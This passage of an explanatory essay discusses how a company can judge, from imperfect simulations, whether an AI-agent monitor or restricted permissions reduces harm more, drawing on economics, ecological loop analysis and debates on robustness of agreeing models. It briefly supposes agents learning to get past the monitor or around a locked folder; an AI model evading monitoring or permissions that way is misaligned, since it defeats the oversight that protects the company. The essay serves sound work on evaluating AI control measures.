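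The company doesn't know the specific errors, but it can judge how similar they are likely to be. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 10 points and *k* is 1. If the two errors are unrelated, the simulation has a 76% chance of ranking the monitor first. If their correlation is 0.8, the chance is 94%. This is a reason to trust a simulation more when it compares two versions of a monitor than when it compares a monitor with permissions, since the two versions will probably share most of their errors. But similar measures also tend to have similar effects, which reduces this advantage. If the true gap were 3 points instead of 10, the chance of ranking the two measures correctly would be only 68%, even with a correlation of 0.8.

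### What a safety factor can change

The safety factor that Reid and colleagues propose corrects for *k*, so applying the same factor to both measures doesn't change their order. But the company may trust its simulation of one measure more than the other, and then the two need different factors. Perhaps it has tested restricted permissions on an exact copy of its file system but can only guess how its staff will respond to the monitor's alerts. With a factor of 2 for permissions and 3 for the monitor, the simulated 20 and 15 harmful actions become 40 and 45, and permissions rank as the safer measure. The order reverses whenever the monitor's factor is more than a third larger than the one for permissions. The company should therefore focus on estimating the ratio of the two factors rather than their overall size.

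An error that scales every count by the same factor can still change which measure the company should buy. Suppose the monitor costs $1,000 a month more than permissions, and each harmful action costs $100 to put right. If the monitor prevents 5 more harmful actions a month, it saves $500, which doesn't cover the extra cost. If the true numbers are three times as high, it prevents 15 more and saves $1,500, which covers it. The monitor prevents more harm in both cases but is the better purchase only in the second. A directional claim is enough to choose a purchase only if the company compared the measures on equal budgets, or if the more effective one costs no more.

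A uniform factor also matters when the company needs to know whether either measure is good enough, not just which is better. If the company accepts at most 30 harmful actions a month, both measures pass without the factor and both fail with a factor of 3.

### When theory gives the sign without numbers

Sometimes the direction of an effect follows from how people make decisions, so no simulation is needed to find it. Economists use the term "monotone comparative statics" for the study of when a person's best choice can move only one way as circumstances change. Milgrom and Shannon (1994) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for this in *Monotone Comparative Statics*.

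For a single decision, the main requirement is called single crossing. As some circumstance increases, the larger of two options may go from worse than the smaller one to better, but it must never go back to being worse. If this holds for every pair of options, the best choice never gets smaller as the circumstance increases.

The company's staff, for example, have to decide how many tasks to give to agents. Suppose *n* tasks are worth *B*(*n*) to them, each task has a probability *q* of a harmful action that gets through, and each such action costs them *L*. Their payoff is *B*(*n*) − *qLn*. The advantage of a larger number of tasks, *m*, over a smaller number, *n*, is

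*B*(*m*) − *B*(*n*) − *qL*(*m* − *n*)

A better monitor lowers *q*, which always raises the advantage of the larger number. So if staff choose what is best for them, a better monitor never makes them use agents less. This holds for any values of *B* and *L*, even if extra tasks don't have diminishing returns.

The argument fails if the measure also changes what the tasks are worth. Restricted permissions lower *q*, but they also make agents less useful, which lowers *B*. Staff might then use agents more or less than before, and we can't tell which from theory alone. A monitor that often interrupts harmless work has the same problem.

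When people make several decisions at once, the theory also requires the decisions to complement one another, as well as each complementing the circumstance that changes, according to *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025). Suppose staff choose how many tasks and how much access to give agents. If wider access makes each extra task more valuable, a safeguard that encourages one encourages the other. But if agents with wider access can do the same work in fewer tasks, a better safeguard might lead to wider access and fewer tasks. The paper also proves that the conditions can be considerably weaker when someone compares only two situations, such as the same decision-maker under two regimes. Safety measures usually fit this case, because a company either adopts one or doesn't.

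These results also assume that people consistently choose what is best for them. Staff who stop using agents because the monitor's alerts frighten them would violate this assumption, even if the alerts show that the monitor is working.

### When a safeguard encourages wider use

Knowing that staff will use agents more isn't enough to tell whether total harm will rise or fall. The monitor makes each task safer, but more tasks mean more chances for something to go wrong.

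The biologist Richard Levins developed a method called loop analysis in the 1970s for problems like this, in which people know the direction of each influence but not its strength. The analyst draws an arrow for each influence and marks it plus or minus. Here there are four:

- The monitor directly lowers harm (minus).
- The monitor makes staff more willing to use agents (plus).
- More use causes more harm (plus).
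- More harm makes staff use agents less (minus).

Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of its effect. The direct path from the monitor to harm is negative, and the path through wider use is positive, so the overall effect is ambiguous. *Loop Analyst*, a program that does this analysis, marks such effects with a question mark in its table of predictions.

A little algebra shows what would settle the question. Let *u* be the change in monthly tasks, in thousands, after the company installs the monitor, and let *h* be the change in monthly harmful actions. Then

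*u* = *a* − *bh*

*h* = *cu* − *d*

The monitor's direct effects are to attract *a* thousand extra tasks and prevent *d* harmful actions. Each extra thousand tasks adds *c* harmful actions, and each extra harmful action drives away *b* thousand tasks. All four numbers are positive. Solving the two equations gives

*u* = (*a* + *bd*) / (1 + *bc*)

*h* = (*ac* − *d*) / (1 + *bc*)

The first result is always positive, so use rises. The second is negative only if *ac* is less than *d*. Staff's reaction to incidents, *b*, makes the change in harm smaller but can't reverse it, so the company can find the sign without measuring *b*.

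With the company's figures, *d* is 35, because the monitor stops 35 of the original 50 harmful actions. Harmful actions still get through in 0.15% of tasks, so *c* is 1.5. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.1. Use then rises by about 6,500 tasks a month, and harm falls from 50 to about 25, rather than to the 15 the company expected. To increase harm, the monitor would have to attract more than 23,000 extra tasks a month through its direct effect. That seems unlikely in a company that started with 10,000, so the prediction that the monitor reduces harm is fairly safe.

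Which measure ranks first can depend on whether harm is counted in total or per task. Suppose restricted permissions make agents less useful, which exactly offsets the staff's greater confidence in them, so use stays at 10,000 tasks a month. Permissions then let through 20 harmful actions a month and the monitor 25. The monitor is still safer per task, because agents do more tasks under it. Two managers could therefore correctly choose different measures from the same simulation if one cares about total harm and the other about harm per task.

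### Food webs with too many paths

Ecologists have studied how quickly the direction of an effect becomes unpredictable as a system gets larger. For example, they might ask whether a fish will become more or less common if people keep hunting its predator. Dambacher and colleagues (2003) note that measuring the strength of every interaction among *n* species takes *n* experiments, each recording *n* responses, and they found only two published examples in natural systems. Levins's method avoids this work by using only the sign of each interaction.

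Knowing only the sign of each effect, positive or negative, is of limited use for prediction. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) tested predictions on real and simulated food webs. With only about 25 pairwise interactions, there were so many indirect effects that predictions required accurate estimates of the interaction strengths. But even poor estimates gave more certain predictions on average than signs alone. So a company that has only rough numbers should still use them instead of relying on signs alone.

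A simulated deployment can easily reach this size. Eight groups, such as agents, staff, customers and attackers, have 24 links if each group affects three others. Even so, not every conclusion about such a deployment is uncertain, because some paths will be much stronger than others.

Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, found a case where this helps a lot. They generated 5,000 food webs and set the strength of each interaction from the species' body sizes. They then changed the strengths at random, by up to a factor of ten, and counted how many species still responded to a disturbance in the same direction as before. Larger webs were harder to predict, as in earlier work, but webs with more connections were easier. Setting strengths by body size produced a few strong interactions and many weak ones, so disturbances didn't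 spread far along indirect paths. Nothing like body size is known to limit the influences in an AI deployment, so a company can't assume its own simulation has the same pattern of a few strong influences and many weak ones.

*Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (2016) gives formulas for the chance that a predicted direction is wrong, and for how much error the estimated interaction strengths can contain before any direction changes. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) shows how to score each species by how much precise knowledge of it improves the predictions. The equivalent in the company's small loop is to measure how many extra tasks the monitor attracts before measuring how staff react to incidents.

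### Do agreeing models count as evidence?

When a system is too complicated for theory, people often build several simulations and see whether they agree. Philosophers and biologists have argued for decades about how much such agreement proves.

The argument began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Biologists would like models that are general, realistic and precise, but they have to give up some of one quality to get more of the others. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict inequalities, such as one kind of species having a broader diet than another. Even these models contain false simplifications, so Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. His famous phrase for this was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't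 depend on any one simplification.

Levins also described a result that fails this test. Two quite different models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. The models agreed because they shared an unintended flaw, which was that a high growth rate also made populations crash faster whenever they exceeded what the environment could support. Adding one term for outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. If the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1 a year, the population settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/*r*), which is 500 when the growth rate *r* is 0.2 and 800 when it is 0.5.

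Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the general method in 1993. They argued that what all the models imply must be true if one of the models is known to be true, but can be false if every model is false. Their logic is correct, and it applies here because every simulation of a deployment is false in some respect.

The usual answer is that the models aren't false all the way through. They share a core that people have good reason to believe, and they differ in the convenient falsehoods around it. Michael Weisberg turned this into a procedure, which Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, sets out in four steps:

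1. Check whether a group of models gives the same result.
2. Find the core assumption they have in common.
3. State the link between the two: other things being equal, if the core holds, the result follows.
4. Look for conditions that break the link.

Weisberg's main example concerns an insect pest and its predator. In the standard equations, the insect's average population is *m*/(*ab*) and the predator's is *r*/*a*, where *m* is the predator's death rate, *r* is the insect's growth rate, *a* is how effectively the predator attacks and *b* is how well it turns food into offspring. A poison that kills both species raises *m* and lowers *r*, so, surprisingly, the insect becomes more common while the predator becomes rarer. Many other predator-prey models give the same result. Weisberg thought this agreement helped to identify a result worth confirming, but didn't confirm it.

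Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova went further in 2011 and called the method a way to discover hypotheses, not confirm them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, quote and answer their two main arguments. The first is that modellers never replace all their false assumptions, so they can't know that a result comes from the core. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that no model could meet this standard, and that confidence can grow gradually as modellers replace doubtful assumptions. They agree that the method is worthless without evidence for the core itself.

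The second argument is that models are rarely independent, because the same people build them with the same tools. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer with economic models of when industries cluster in one place. The result is the same whether transport costs rise linearly with distance or a fixed share of the goods is lost on the way. Both assumptions are false, but there is no reason to think they distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues also think it helps when rival researchers test a result, because rivals bring different assumptions and have a motive to disprove it.

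Harris isn't persuaded by this defence. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that you weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes the readings. A deployment doesn't cause a simulation's output in this way. Simulations may agree only because of what their builders put in them, so Harris concludes that independence can't justify the method in most cases, and perhaps not in any.

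Climate science has the same dispute. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker concludes that agreement among today's models doesn't by itself make a predicted change likely, or even justify much more confidence in it. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) point out that the weight of such agreement depends on how independent the models are, which climate modellers hadn't evaluated. Physics and measurements separately support the conclusion that greenhouse gases warm the planet, so these criticisms are no reason to doubt it. Dethier replies that the problem lies in counting how many models agree, not in the models themselves, so there should be more informative ways to use them.

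### Which assumptions have to be independent?

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different assumptions. Replacing a false assumption with a different one shows whether a result depends on it, but provides no evidence about the assumptions that stay the same.

Suppose the company has three simulations, each with an 80% chance of ranking the monitor and permissions correctly, and all three rank the monitor first. If their errors are independent and the company initially thought either measure equally likely to be better, the probability that the monitor is better is 0.8<sup>3</sup>/(0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.2<sup>3</sup>), or 98%. But suppose a shared assumption has a 15% chance of making all three pick the wrong measure. Each simulation is still right 80% of the time, but their agreement raises the probability only to about 83%.

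Adding more simulations makes this worse. If ten agreed, the probability would fall to 76%, because ten simulations with separate flaws would often include at least one that disagreed. Perfect agreement among many simulations can therefore be a sign of a shared mistake.

The formula at the start of the section shows that the company should vary assumptions that could favour one measure, such as whether agents learn to get past the monitor or find a way around a locked folder. Two simulations that differ only in something that affects both measures alike, such as the number of tasks, will give the same order even if it is wrong. The rival smallpox models gave the same order of policies, but both assumed that patients infected others mostly before the rash, which favoured mass vaccination. In the simulated AI market, language models and written rules gave nearly the same directions, but both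 versions used the same scoring formula.

Before counting how many simulations agree, the company should list the assumptions that could favour one measure over the other, and cross off those that differ between the simulations. If "agents never learn" is still on the list, ten agreeing simulations are no better than one as evidence that the ranking would hold if agents did learn.

Disagreement between simulations can also mislead. Suppose five simulations put the monitor's lead at 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2 harmful actions a month. The signs differ, but in every simulation the two measures are about equally good. Similarly, in many places where climate models differ on whether rainfall will increase or decrease, the change is very likely to be small. If the monitor's leads were instead 8, −7, 6, −9 and 5, the choice between the measures would matter and the simulations couldn't settle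 it.

### Stating a claim so that it can fail

The claim "monitoring works better than restrictions" is almost impossible to refute. If restrictions work better at one company, someone can say that the company had a poor monitor, unusual tasks or a bad year. A useful directional claim specifies the measures, the conditions, the smallest difference that counts and an observation that would refute it.

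| Part of the claim | Too vague to fail | Specific enough to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Monitoring is better than restrictions | Version 3 of the monitor is better than the current permissions, on the same yearly budget |
| Conditions | In normal use | With the company's present agents and instructions, while the monitor catches at least 70% of planted test actions |
| Smallest gap | Fewer harmful actions | At least 2 fewer per 10,000 tasks |
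| Refuting observation | None | In a year with half the tasks under each measure, the monitor lets through at least 13 more than permissions |

The claim is about harm per 10,000 tasks, so it leaves out any harm from wider use. The company would need a separate claim for that.

The figure of 13 takes chance into account. Suppose the claim is only just true, with 18 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks under the monitor and 20 under permissions. Over a year of 60,000 tasks each, the monitor would let through 108 harmful actions on average and permissions would let through 120. About one time in twenty, the monitor would by chance let through at least 13 more than permissions.

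The same allowance makes the test weak. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of the planted actions but only 55% of the real ones, which makes it worse than permissions. The year's results would then refute the claim only a little more than half the time. The company can improve its chances of catching such an error by also testing the simulation's prediction about leaks and deletions, which takes only two or three months. If that prediction failed, the simulation's ranking of the monitor first would lose its basis, though this wouldn't prove that the monitor is worse overall.

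Conditions can also serve as excuses, because if the monitor does badly, its supporters will probably find one that didn't hold that year. The company should therefore include only conditions it can measure, and record whether they held before anyone sees the counts of harmful actions. Ye and colleagues also recommend that researchers state which assumptions they never tested. For this claim, those might include the assumptions that agents don't learn from being stopped and that the company keeps the same model all year. If the company changes its model in July, the claim covers only the months before the change, and half a year of data is too little to refute it unless the monitor does very badly.
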